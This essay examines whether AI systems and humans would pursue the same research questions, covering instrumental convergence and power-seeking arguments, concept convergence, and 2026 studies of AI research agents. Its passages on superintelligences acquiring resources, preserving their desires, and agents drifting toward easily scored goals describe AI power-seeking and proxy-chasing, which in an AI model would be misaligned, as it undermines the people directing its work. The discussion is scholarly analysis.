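Two agents can therefore want very different amounts of knowledge about the same subject. Suppose the umbrella and theorem systems both need to know how much copper expands as it warms. The umbrella system expects to lose 100 units of resources on parts that don't fit because of errors in its current figure, and the theorem system expects to lose 1,000,000 on cracked chips because of errors in its own. The losses are proportional to the square of the error, so halving the error removes three-quarters of the remaining loss. Each round of measurement halves the error and uses 1 unit of resources.

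| Round of measurement | Saving for the umbrella system | Saving for the theorem system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 750,000 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 11,719 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 2,930 |
| 10 | less than 0.001 | 2.9 |
| 11 | less than 0.001 | 0.7 |

The umbrella system stops after four rounds, because a fifth would use more resources than it saved. The theorem system completes ten and gets a figure 64 times as precise. Both systems study the expansion of copper, but only the theorem system measures the later decimal places.

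Omohundro's resource balance principle is a general rule for such choices. It says that a rational system moves resources between its parts until an extra unit would do equal good in each. He applies the rule to the effort a system spends on mathematical theorems and to how it assigns words to concepts. Two systems that followed the rule perfectly would still divide their research differently if they had different goals, because the same theorem would be worth more to one than to the other.

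Bostrom gives several reasons why an agent might not want more knowledge. Learning takes time, and knowledge takes up storage. An agent with access to reliable experts may need to know little itself. Bostrom also gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal that stops needing intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

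An agent might even give up resources to stay ignorant. In the standard model information never has negative value, but Bostrom points out that the model assumes other agents can't see into the agent's mind. Gallow describes a case where they can. A superintelligence that wants only paperclips knows that someone has analysed its program and predicted whether it will hand over one paperclip at the end of a game. If the prediction was yes, the superintelligence has already received 100. Once it learns the prediction, it will have no reason to hand over anything, so the predictor will have foreseen a refusal and given it nothing. If it gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, it can expect to hand over the last one and finish with 9. This result depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, and a system that could bind itself in advance to hand over the paperclip would finish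 with 99 and have no need to stay ignorant.

Bostrom also lists reasons why a superintelligence with no serious rivals might leave some technology undeveloped. It might have no use for the technology, or find that developing it would take too many resources. It might object to the technology on the basis of its values, have promised not to build it, or worry that it would make rebellion easier. He still expects such a system to want very capable manufacturing and self-replicating spacecraft, because these would help with an extremely wide range of goals.

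### Desires drawn at random

Even if knowledge would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent will try to get it. Gallow separates these two claims in Bostrom's thesis, as does Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his goals, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money.

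He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and draws her desires at random to find out what an intelligent agent would be likely to pursue. Each possible history of the world gets a score for how much she would like it. Every history has the same chance of a high score, and the scores are independent of one another. He proves that, for any two plans she might follow, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If her only options were to spend a year learning chemistry or a year dancing, she would be equally likely to prefer either.

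When Sia has more than two options, she is more likely to choose some than others. One bias is towards options that leave less to chance. An option with one certain result might score very high or very low, while an option with a thousand possible results gets an average of their scores, which is usually close to the middle. If she chooses between two certain options and an extremely uncertain one, she picks the uncertain one only when both of the others score below average, which happens about 25% of the time. She picks each certain option about 37.5% of the time. Gallow thinks this bias makes her somewhat less likely to improve her mind or her technology, because the results are hard to foresee.

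Another bias is towards options that allow more choices later. If Sia can take one of ten prizes, offered on ten successive days, she has only a one-in-ten chance of liking the first one best, so she waits on the first day 90% of the time. Learning chemistry might be like waiting, because it could make many other projects possible. Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping her desires unchanged, but none towards acquiring resources or technology in general. He doesn't claim to know which bias would be strongest in a realistic decision.

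Convergence is still possible when the odds between any two plans are even, because many plans can share a first step. If 900 of Sia's 1,000 possible plans begin with research and she is equally likely to choose each of the 1,000, she has a 90% chance of beginning with research.

Technology can also help without giving an agent more moves. Suppose Sia has 100 lamps and wants a particular pattern of on and off, drawn at random. On average, 50 lamps will be wrong. She has ten moves and can switch one lamp with each, so she'll usually finish with about 40 still wrong. But if she spends her first move learning how to switch any ten lamps at once, she can usually correct all the wrong lamps with about five more moves. Learning first is better for almost every pattern she could want.

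This works because Sia cares only about the final pattern. In Gallow's version, she might also care how she spends her moves, and random desires are as likely to make her hate learning as love it. He thinks we shouldn't rule out such desires, since a system that loves calculating digits of pi may not want to take a break. So whether agents tend to seek knowledge depends largely on whether their goals are about results they could reach in many ways or about everything that happens along the way.

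In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney takes the first approach, in which agents care about final outcomes. He counts information as a form of power and finds some truth in the idea that agents with most goals would seek power. But he also proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, learning chemistry and learning Portuguese each make some things possible that the other does not. He thinks the idea that agents would seek power predicts more about those with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

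Real AI systems don't get their desires at random. Gallow acknowledges that a system trained for some task may be more likely to want to do that task than to have any other particular desire. If companies train systems to produce things like new drugs or cheaper batteries, the case of the lamps is probably a better guide to the systems' research than a model that gives every possible history a random score.

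### When the shared questions run out

A system may also answer the shared instrumental questions first, because cheaper electricity and faster chips make all its other work easier. It can then turn to questions that matter only to its own goal.

Suppose that two machines with different goals share 9,000 instrumental questions, and each also has an endless supply of its own. Each machine answers 1,000 questions a year and spends 90% of its effort on the shared ones until they run out after ten years.

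| Years of research | Questions each has answered | Shared questions among them | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 20 | 20,000 | 9,000 | 45% |
| 100 | 100,000 | 9,000 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 9,000 | 0.9% |

In their fifth year, 90% of the two machines' work would be on the same questions, but from the eleventh year on they would have no current questions in common. Someone who compared them only in the fifth year might conclude that their interests were nearly the same.

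Each machine's later research depends on its final questions, the ones it pursues for their own sake. The theorem system will never run out of theorems. The umbrella system has no final questions, so it might almost stop doing research once it knew how to make umbrellas about as well as anyone could. Humans have many final questions, and if a machine shared them, its research would continue to overlap with ours after the engineering was finished.

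Physical limits suggest that some instrumental questions will run out. A power station that turns 90% of its fuel's energy into electricity can't get more than about 11% extra electricity from the same fuel, however much anyone learns. But Bostrom gives an example of an instrumental question that need never end. A system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them, check that there were 32 and that they met the specification, and then check again. Each test would be less useful than the last, but the system would go on testing if it had nothing better to do and testing had no downside. It might also keep acquiring resources to run the tests. Few other inquirers would want to know whether those particular paperclips were the right length, so this research would do little to keep two agendas similar.

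Competition could create more shared questions. If several machines threaten one another, every new defence gives the others a reason to look for a new attack, so all of them have to keep studying computer security and one another's plans. In the example above, suppose rivalry produced 100 new shared questions every year from the eleventh year on, and each machine answered them as they arose. After 1,000 years, about 11% of the questions each had answered would be shared, instead of 0.9%. A single machine without rivals would have no such questions.

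### Questions that humans have already answered

People long ago answered many of the questions that almost any agent needs answered. A machine trying to build something needs to know the melting point of iron, but it can look it up, and human chemists don't spend their time on that question either. Humans and machines would share this knowledge, but neither would still be researching it.

If people had already answered 8,000 of the 9,000 shared questions, machines that started with human knowledge would have 1,000 left. At 900 a year, they would finish in a little over thirteen months instead of ten years. Two sciences could therefore use almost the same physics and chemistry while asking very few of the same questions.

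Some of the shared questions are still open, such as how to build a cheap fusion reactor. Human physicists and a machine that needed power could be working on that question at the same time. If the machine published a design that worked, the physicists could stop looking for one too.

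## Whether one world leads every inquirer to the same concepts

All seventeen questions in the example about diseases, theorems and umbrellas use human terms, such as electricity, factories and cancer. A machine that needed power would have to learn what makes a current flow, but it might have no concept that matches "electricity". If its concepts differed from human ones, it could need much of the same knowledge as people and still ask different questions.

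Many people expect all inquirers to reach the same concepts because they study the same world. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought we could talk to aliens about science and mathematics because they share our universe. Rescher (1987), in *The Anthropomorphic Character of Human Science*, calls this the one-world, one-science argument and rejects it.

Most of the debate is about aliens, who are a harder case than machines. If aliens would share our concepts, AI systems probably would too. AI systems learn from human writing, so they might share our concepts even if aliens wouldn't.

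### The simplest possible machines

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave two reasons to think that aliens would share some of our concepts. The first, in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985), is that every mind has limited time, space and materials, and needs ideas such as object, cause and goal to manage them. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of features. A mind that treated each scene as an indivisible whole would never see the same thing twice, so it couldn't learn from experience. By grouping features that stay together into objects, a mind can recognise the same object in a new scene.

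Minsky's second reason is that simple ideas are sparse, meaning that an idea that resembles a very simple one is usually either identical to it or much more complicated. He got this from an experiment in which he and his student Daniel Bobrow began to list all possible Turing machines. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. For each combination of the machine's state and the symbol it reads, a rule gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. In one standard version, with two symbols, *n* working states and a state in which the machine stops, there are (4*n* + 4)²ⁿ possible machines. That is 64 machines with one working state, 20,736 with two and 16,777,216 with three.

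Minsky and Bobrow examined the first few thousand machines on their list. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon began repeating the same steps forever. The few that did anything interesting all did a kind of counting, repeatedly making a string of symbols one symbol longer. Minsky concluded that a mind that tries simple processes first will find counting long before it finds anything similar to counting but not the same.

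Arithmetic is also hard to change. Suppose someone tries to do without the number 4 and says that 2 + 2 is 5. Then 5, 7 and 9 have to be even, and in the end the person has only renamed the old numbers. If they instead treat 139 and 145 as the same number, then 6 equals 0, and a farmer with four sheep who buys five more would have three.

The experiment depends on what counts as simple, though, which can vary with the language used to describe a process. Suppose a 1,000-bit program can translate descriptions in either direction between two languages. The length of the shortest description of anything can then differ by at most 1,000 bits between them. So if one idea is more than 2,000 bits shorter than another in one language, it is also shorter in the other. For smaller gaps, the order can reverse. Minsky's machines with three working states take only 24 bits each to specify, so the 2,000-bit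 threshold can't guarantee that minds with a very different starting language would find counting early. Wolfram's test for interesting theorems had the same problem when he switched to Nand.

Minsky calls his own arguments very weak. He says they may apply only to early stages of mental evolution, when beings are still concerned with survival and controlling their surroundings, and a superintelligence might be well past that stage. He also expects sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which can have many variations. Most research questions involve such ideas. Two inquirers who both had numbers could also use them very differently, with one studying primes and the other only counting sheep.

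### What the inquirer contributes

Rescher describes science as the product of an interaction between nature and investigators. Aliens would study the same nature, but he expects their science to differ from ours in its formulation, topics and concepts. These differences don't all affect questions in the same way.

A different formulation may leave the questions almost unchanged. Swartz (2001) notes in *Beyond Experience* that some nineteenth-century physicists defined mass by how strongly a body attracts other bodies, which let them express it in units of length and time alone. In these units, the Earth has a mass of about 400,000 cubic kilometres per second squared. An inquirer who used only this system would never ask for the value of the gravitational constant, which measures how strongly a kilogram attracts things, because their system has no kilograms. But they might ask for the mass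 of a litre of water in their own units, and they could find it with the same experiment we use to measure the constant.

Different topics have a larger effect. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, suggests that if Newton had started from geology instead of astronomy, the laws of heat and diffusion might have come before those of motion and gravity. He also quotes the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who said in 1962 that our science "has concentrated on asking certain questions at the expense of others". Oppenheimer thought we rarely notice this because the choice is so deeply built into what we know.

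Different concepts can change what a question presupposes. Biologists have several concepts of a species. Under one, two populations belong to the same species if they can interbreed. This definition works well for finches but not for bacteria, which reproduce by dividing. A machine that had studied only bacteria might therefore never ask what keeps two species from interbreeding. It might classify bacteria by their ancestry or by the chemicals they consume, and each system would lead to different questions.

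In *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016), the blogger kfbaker uses the same example to argue that different concepts needn't prevent understanding, since biologists who prefer different definitions of a species still follow one another's work. kfbaker accepts that several sets of concepts can describe the world accurately, but doubts that two radically different sets could. That doubt is harder to support with examples from biology, because they only compare concepts held by humans.

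Some questions may depend less on where an inquirer lives. McGinn, in *Earth Philosophy*, thinks that the content of science varies with the environment, but that aliens would also face the problems of free will and how the mind relates to the body. If he is right, a machine might share more questions with our philosophers than with our marine biologists.

### Worms in the mud

Jerome Rothstein tried to imagine inquirers as different from people as possible. The worms in his *Wiggleworm Physics* (1962) are highly intelligent, but they live in cold, black mud on the sea floor and have only touch, taste and a sense of temperature. Rothstein asks whether they could still arrive at our concepts of space and time.

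He begins with a worm that has one sensation after another and remembers their order. It learns that a new sensation can always interrupt, so another event can fit between any two. From this it could form the idea of a continuous line of time. If it slides past a pebble twice, it feels the same series of sensations twice. Time never repeats, so the worm can infer that something outside it does, and that this has at least one dimension. It can also choose to approach the pebble or avoid it, which gives a second dimension of space.

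Rothstein derives the third dimension of space from algebra. He argues that the facts about the world must stay the same when the worm changes its starting point or scale of measurement, and that these changes must form a certain kind of number system. Mathematicians know of exactly three such systems, with one, two and four dimensions. The worm has already found three dimensions, including time, so Rothstein concludes that there must be four.

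The algebra doesn't depend on how many dimensions the mud really has, so it can't establish that number. Worms in a world with five dimensions of space could follow the same steps and conclude that there were three. The earlier steps are more convincing because they require only memory and the ability to repeat an action.

Even if the worms reached our concepts, they would reach them in a different order. Rothstein expects them to find topology, the study of how things connect, more elementary than the geometry we learn at school, because their bodies stretch and so they have no natural rulers. He also thinks they would be less likely to treat space and time as unrelated, as human physicists did until Einstein's theory of relativity. Worms and people could therefore work on different problems for a long time, even while sharing a world and most of their concepts.

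### Did physics have to find quarks?

Philosophers have argued about whether human science could have turned out differently. In *How Inevitable Are the Results of Successful Science?*, Hacking asks whether, if a result is correct, any successful investigation of roughly the same subject would at least imply it. Kinzel describes two opposing answers in *State of the field*. The physicist Steven Weinberg thinks that physics will eventually arrive at the same final theory whatever culture it starts from. Andrew Pickering, who wrote a history of particle physics, thinks that physics after the Second World War could have been just as successful without quarks.

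Even if Weinberg is right, humans and machines could pursue very different questions. Hacking asks only about investigations of roughly the same subject. Two civilisations might agree about quarks whenever both studied them, even if one built a single particle accelerator and then spent ten thousand years studying ocean currents.

According to Kinzel, the philosopher Léna Soler thinks that a serious claim of contingency must involve an alternative science that we can't reconcile with ours, such as one with an incompatible list of what exists, and she expects the argument to depend on whether the two would converge in the long run. But two sciences could ask different questions throughout inquiry even if they were compatible and agreed completely at the end. Kinzel also describes pluralists, who think that several approaches to one subject can all succeed, partly because they address different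 questions.

Another possibility is that a different science could succeed but people could never develop it. *Scientific realism and the contingency of the history of science* points out that we might lack the resources, or might have started from the wrong place. The chapter is about human history, but the point matters more for machines, which might have those resources or start somewhere else.

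Aylward argues in *Against Defaultism and Towards Localism in the Contingency/Inevitability Conversation* that the answer needn't be the same for all of science. This seems right. It is hard to imagine a successful chemistry that measured the melting point of iron and got it badly wrong, but easy to imagine a successful biology with a different definition of a species.

The philosopher André Kukla raises a problem that would remain even if everyone had the same concepts. Nobody knows every truth, so two civilisations might know different ones. As kfbaker explains, Kukla thinks we have no idea how likely their knowledge is to overlap at all, so we can't say that overlap is likely. kfbaker replies that modern physics covers everything from the smallest scale to the largest, so aliens must study things at some scale that we study too. But a dentist and a watchmaker both work at the scale of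 a millimetre and have few questions in common. A better reply, at least for machines, is that people choose the data they learn from, so we aren't completely ignorant of their starting point.

### Discoveries made more than once

When several people independently make the same discovery, the world can seem to have led them to it. *Measure for Measure* describes this as the intuitive case for thinking that scientific results are inevitable. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber studied 264 cases, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three.

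Chance could produce similar numbers. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples. On average, two people reach for the same apple 184 times, and three people do so 61 times, which is close to Merton's figures. But no one reaches for 368 of the apples. So we could see many double discoveries even if scientists were missing more than a third of the discoveries within their reach.

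Swartz thinks people have made far too much of these cases. Leibniz invented the calculus independently of Newton, but he didn't invent Newton's mechanics. Mathematicians took about two thousand years to get from Euclid's geometry to a non-Euclidean one, which Swartz takes as a sign of how unlikely such ideas are. He thinks aliens are about as likely to produce a Newton as a Beethoven, though he admits he can't prove it.

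The comparison with Beethoven overlooks the fact that other people were asking Newton's question, even if perhaps only Newton could have found the full answer at that time. Nobody but Beethoven was trying to write the *Waldstein* Sonata, but by 1684 Robert Hooke, Edmond Halley and Christopher Wren were all discussing whether a force that weakened with the square of the distance could explain the orbits of the planets.

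All of them, however, belonged to the same scientific society in London. Newton and Leibniz had both studied Descartes's geometry. It isn't surprising that people who have read the same books ask the same questions, and we can't tell how much of their agreement comes from the books and how much from the world.

Societies that had no contact with each other provide better evidence. Swartz gives the number zero as an example of an idea that seems obvious now but took generations of work. The Maya developed a zero independently of Europe and Asia. They formulated numbers differently, counting in twenties instead of tens, but their calendar-makers could ask the same questions about how many days lay between two dates. There are few such cases, and all of them involve human brains.

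Multiple discovery by AI systems could be even weaker evidence than the case of Newton and Leibniz. If a thousand copies of one model, trained on the same text, all reported the same finding, their reports would be closer to one discovery than to a thousand.

### A thousand small physicists

Experimenters can control what artificial inquirers have in common. In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025) trained small neural networks to predict how objects move and tested whether networks that started from different random settings arrived at the same theory.

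Physicists have two standard ways to get an object's motion from a single formula, which we can call *S*. In the Hamiltonian approach, *S* is the energy of motion plus the stored energy. In the Lagrangian approach, at least for ordinary slow-moving objects, it is the energy of motion minus the stored energy. Suppose a weight on a spring has position *x* and velocity *y*, in units where its mass and the spring's stiffness are both 1:

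| Approach | *S* | How to get the acceleration | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian | ½*y*² + ½*x*² | Minus the rate at which *S* changes with *x* | −*x* |
| Lagrangian | ½*y*² − ½*x*² | The rate at which *S* changes with *x* | −*x* |

Each network had to find its own *S* for every physical system it studied and a single rule for turning *S* into an acceleration. The rule could combine any of 172 terms. Fu and colleagues started the networks on the spring, then added a pendulum, gravity, a spring that obeys special relativity, and two invented systems. They repeated the sequence with 1,000 random starting points.

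On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks learned an *S* that looked Hamiltonian. Most switched to something closer to a Lagrangian once gravity and the later systems were included. The networks also relied on fewer terms as the number of systems grew. Some that had done well on the early systems failed on later ones, while others failed at first and recovered as more systems were added.

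In a separate test, 50 networks each learned a single system. Their internal activity looked very different at first, but its main pattern was strongly correlated across networks. Fu and colleagues conclude, with some caveats, that two AI scientists agree.

For the four simplest systems, however, the main pattern in the networks' activity is mostly the correct acceleration. Any two networks that predicted the motion well would share this pattern, even if they had learned different theories. So the correlation shows that the networks produced the same answer, as they were trained to do.

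The switch to the Lagrangian has a similar explanation. Fu and colleagues described each system by position and velocity, but the Hamiltonian approach needs momentum, which isn't simply proportional to velocity in the relativistic systems. They acknowledge that the result is not very surprising, because their choice of coordinates kept the Hamiltonian from fitting well.

They also measured how well they could convert the networks' activity into the terms of each theory, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For a double pendulum, the Lagrangian scored 0.97 and the Hamiltonian 0.73. For the relativistic spring, the scores were nearly the same, at 0.9999 and 0.9995. The networks had the same basic design, and people had chosen the 172 terms, including those a Lagrangian needs. A different design or list of terms might have led to a third theory.

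None of the networks could choose its question, either. Each had to predict the acceleration, and none could ask why springs break.

### Do larger models see the same world?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a reason to expect larger systems to share concepts too. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has convenient summaries that most minds will discover. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but constant collisions scramble almost all the details of their movements. Only the air's volume, temperature and pressure remain useful for predicting how hard it will push on a piston. People and machines with very different designs would probably all use something like these quantities to make that prediction.

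An inquirer with another purpose might need a different summary. Temperature, for example, is little help in predicting where one molecule will be in a billionth of a second. The hypothesis is therefore most plausible for inquirers who already want to predict the same sorts of things.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues claimed that AI models trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same internal picture of the world. One of their tests used about a thousand photographs with captions. For each photograph, they found the ten others that a vision model represented as most similar, and the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to that photograph's caption. They then counted how many of the ten matched. Better language models matched the vision models more closely. The highest score was about 0.16, far below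 the 1 that would mean all ten always matched, but well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance.

Later work has supported part of the hypothesis and weakened the rest. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha and colleagues built a program that translates one text model's internal codes into another's without training on matching pairs. It could hardly have worked unless the codes shared some structure. But the models had all learned from human text, so that structure may have come from us.

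*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity between models go up simply because the networks are larger. After correcting for this, most of the apparent similarity in how the models arranged things overall disappeared. The models were still similar to some extent in which things they placed close together.

Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that even this kind of agreement between vision and language models falls substantially when the test includes millions of examples instead of about a thousand. If a small collection has only two photographs of dogs, two models need only recognise dogs to agree that those photographs belong together. In a collection with 50,000 dogs, they also have to agree about which dogs are most alike, and one model may compare them by colour and the other by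 what they are doing.

As in the dark matter example, agreement depends on the level of detail. Models that divide the world into dogs, cars and trees as we do might still divide dogs into different kinds than we do, and research questions are usually about something much more specific than dogs.

### Lessons from a chess program

People may be able to learn concepts that a machine has and they lack. Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero and published the results in 2025 as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. They searched the program's internal activity for patterns connected with its choice of plan. To find unfamiliar ones, they selected the patterns that AlphaZero's own games accounted for better than human games did. They then kept only those patterns whose examples could teach a weaker version of the program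 to play more like the stronger one.

Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts. They then studied the moves AlphaZero would have played and tried new positions, on which all four did better. Four players are too few to rule out that some of the improvement came from practice, but the result suggests that people can understand some machine concepts that are absent from human play.

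The study by Schut and colleagues doesn't show that people could learn all of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers had already discarded those they couldn't teach to a weaker program. The discarded concepts may include the ones people would find hardest.

AlphaZero and the grandmasters also shared a question, which move to play, even though their concepts partly differed. Conversely, inquirers can share concepts but ask different questions. A chess historian may understand an opening exactly as a grandmaster does and spend years asking why players in the 1920s gave it up, a question AlphaZero had no way to ask.

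## What AI systems investigate when they have a choice

AlphaZero could only work out which move to play, but a system built on a large language model can write a research question about almost anything. Researchers have begun to record which questions such systems write when they have some choice. The amount of choice varies a lot. Some systems had to propose a study after reading five papers, some chose how to approach a question that people had set, and some were given only a general research area. In one experiment, they had no task at all.

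### Five papers and a request for something new

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, analysed 219,655 research ideas that AI agents wrote in 12 fields, from medicine to sociology. They first sorted human papers into 155 research areas, such as offshore wind power and pancreatic cancer treatment, by grouping those that cited the same earlier work. They then gave an agent five related papers from one area and asked for a new idea, with a question and a method.

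They used five language models and five agent frameworks, which are programs that organise a model's work. The simplest framework sent the model a single request. The other four had it work through several steps, such as criticising its own draft or ranking rival hypotheses in a tournament, and let it search for more papers. All five prompted the model for novel ideas, and one prompt specified ideas "very innovative and unlike anything seen before".

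Tang and Yang measured variety with a program that turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. For example, if each list had only two numbers, the lists (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) would be 0.4 apart.

| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
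| Average distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's common topics covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

In the first row, the human papers are the starting papers themselves, and the AI ideas were 7.5% less varied than those papers. Mathematics was the only field without this pattern, and even there the AI ideas stayed closer to their starting papers than later human work did. Using several models didn't add much variety. Ideas from two different models were 0.570 apart on average, less than the distance between two human papers.

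The other two rows compare the AI ideas with later human papers that cite at least one of the five. This probably exaggerates the gap in distance, because an agent had to build on all five papers, while a human paper counted even if it was about something else and cited just one of them for a statistical technique. The gap also depends on the framework. The average distance was 0.265 with a single request and no search, and 0.382 in the framework that required something unlike anything seen before.

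For the last row, Tang and Yang took the most frequent 10% of keywords from each field's papers in the following year and counted how many appeared in the ideas. They also scored each idea by the citations of the 20 human papers most similar to it. The AI ideas scored 21% lower than the later human papers, but this score is a rough guide at best. When they used the same method to predict the citations of human papers, the correlation with the real citations was only 0.155.

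The agents usually took a research question from the five human-written papers they started with and proposed a new method for answering it. Only 10.5% of their ideas had a question that was absent from those papers, while 90.4% had a new method. New questions were more common in sociology and business than in engineering and the natural sciences.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was stronger than the other four models, which were open models with between 8 and 35 billion parameters (small for 2026), but its ideas were the least varied of all (0.518, against 0.585 for the matching human papers). It also covered about half as many of the next year's topics as human papers did. However, its ideas resembled papers that were cited about as often as the later human work.

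A more serious limitation is that each agent started from only five papers, because most of the frameworks couldn't fit more into a model's working memory. A human researcher who had read only five papers might also stay close to them.

### Guessing what people would do next

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave agents far more to read, between 30,000 and 95,000 papers from before 2026 for each of four areas of AI research. They let the agents search these papers and write proposals, then compared more than 90,000 proposals, from six language models, with the papers that people published between January and August 2026. One language model summarised each document's problem, motivation, approach and plan, and another judged which of these matched.

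Zhong and colleagues also compared the 2026 papers with one another to see how much overlap is normal among people. These scored only 11% to 14%, depending on the area, so people in the same field rarely have the same idea either. The AI proposals averaged about 18% of that human level, or roughly 2%.

Some of this gap may come from what people read in 2026. Human authors could respond to papers and new AI models that appeared that spring, and two of them might have the same idea because they had read the same news. The agents could search only papers from 2025 and before. To control for this, Zhong and colleagues would have needed human researchers who had read nothing published after 2025.

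The agents came up with the same problems as people more often than the same ways of solving them. In the area of automated research, Llama 4 Scout matched the problem in 7% of human papers when it was free to choose, but the research plan in only 0.4%. When Zhong and colleagues compared the human papers with one another, the figures were 19% for problems and 3% for plans.

Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, found the same difference in another way. They took 152 papers that a leading machine-learning conference had picked for oral presentation. For each one, they gave an agent summaries of the papers it cited and a broad direction such as "Agent Safety". They then checked the agent's ideas against a list of elements from the real paper. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, fully recovered these shares of them:

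| Element of the human idea | Best AI idea for each paper | All AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | 42% | 24% |
| Gap in earlier research | 16% | 5% |
| Motivation | 12% | 5% |
| Method | 12% | 5% |

Si and colleagues compared the agent only with the people who had written each paper, so this result doesn't show that the agent failed. Other experts with the same references would presumably have proposed other papers. The low agreement among human papers in the study by Zhong and colleagues suggests that this would happen often.

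Si and colleagues checked 20 cases by hand and found that 17 of the agent's ideas mainly combined elements of the papers it had read, while none of the corresponding human ideas did. A language model that checked the whole set classified 78.4% of the agent's ideas the same way.

### A thousand proposals from one model

Zhong and colleagues also counted how many different tasks and methods the proposals covered, but only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in automated research. They used as many proposals as there were human papers.

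| Source | Tasks | Methods | Pairs of task and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 200 | 268 | 2,871 |
| Agents that knew only the area | 36 | 103 | 710 |
| Agents that saw which directions were popular | 39 | 114 | 847 |
| Agents with a topic each | 125 | 191 | 1,734 |
| Agents with a topic each that saw one another's proposals | 192 | 220 | 3,441 |

When the agents chose freely, they used 36 tasks, while people used 200. This isn't very surprising, because every proposal came from the same model with the same instructions. It is a bit like asking one person for an idea more than a thousand times and comparing the answers with those of a whole profession. Artiles and colleagues likewise found that language models produced many near-duplicates when asked for new combinations of ideas.

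Telling the agents which directions were crowded hardly increased the variety of their proposals, but giving them different topics did. When they had different topics and could also see one another's proposals, they covered nearly as many tasks as people did. So the lack of variety seems to come largely from how the agents were organised, which anyone running them could change. A very capable system that divided topics among its copies would not have to be as repetitive as these agents.

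Zhong and colleagues increased the number of proposals from two of the models by 3.8 to 17 times, but the match with human ideas still levelled off well below the human level.

### The pull of easy questions

People often study what is easy to study. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested whether AI agents do the same. They used Station, a simulated research community where six agents run experiments, write papers and read each other's work.

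Du and Chung gave the agents the main question from a published paper, hid its findings and turned off internet access. The agents decided for themselves which directions to pursue. Across three such questions, they rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with at most 20.6% for the other systems Du and Chung tried.

The agents did worst, at 41.9%, when studying how a type of neural network remembers and forgets. The human researchers had tried to explain forgetting. The agents often tried to improve the network's memory instead, which gave them a score after each experiment that they would not have had for an explanation.

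Du and Chung had already taken steps against this. One agent supervised the others and held them to their plans, and the agents periodically had to stop and reconsider whether their work was important. On a question about whether a game-playing network makes plans, removing both measures reduced the share of findings recovered from 75.8% to 57.9%.

The agents also made 24 proposals on the planning question that didn't overlap with the original paper's findings. One of the paper's authors gave 75% of them a score of 1 or 2 out of 5 and said that they focused too much on minor details. This was the only rater, and someone who helped write the paper may prefer its questions. Even if the rating is fair, questions about minor details are also common in human science.

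In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) let an agent propose several questions, pick one, do the research on a laptop and write a paper. In one run, 7 of the agent's 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data. Fujimura had limited the agent's storage and computing, and it seemed to be getting its topics from its own working conditions.

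After he changed the instructions, he ran the agent five more times. None of the runs had access to the others, but all five listed the same set of numerical summaries of satellite images as a promising technology, and four of the final papers used it. The instructions partly explain this, because they required a recent technology with public data and a public way to check the answers, and few technologies qualify.

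Easy access to data may influence people in the same way when they use AI as a tool. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* is both the title and the conclusion of a 2026 *Nature* paper by Hao, Xu and colleagues. People who use these tools still choose their own questions. But if the tools draw them towards the same well-documented subjects that attract AI agents, human and AI research agendas will overlap more, even if people would have preferred to study something else.

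### What one sentence can change

Before the final five runs, Fujimura carried out 13 others, changing the instructions as he went. These are some of the results:

| What the instructions said about the area | Model | Candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | gpt-6-sol | 2 of 2 on mathematics | A version of the birthday problem |
| Computer science, for readers who are future AI researchers | Claude Opus 5.5 | 16 of 19 on the behaviour of AI or on research practice | Whether AI agents check their work less when results support their hypothesis |
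| Computer science, for human researchers and practitioners | gpt-6.1-sol | 11 of 15 on computer systems | Ranking search results |
| Any field, with a hint to study social problems using open data | gpt-6.1-sol | 14 of 15 on social problems | Monitoring industrial chemicals in drinking water |

In the last two rows, the same model went from computer systems to drinking water after Fujimura removed the field from the instructions and added a sentence about social problems. He also changed other parts of the instructions, and he treats these runs as observations, not controlled experiments. But the shift was large and closely matched the new sentence, so the sentence probably had a lot to do with it.

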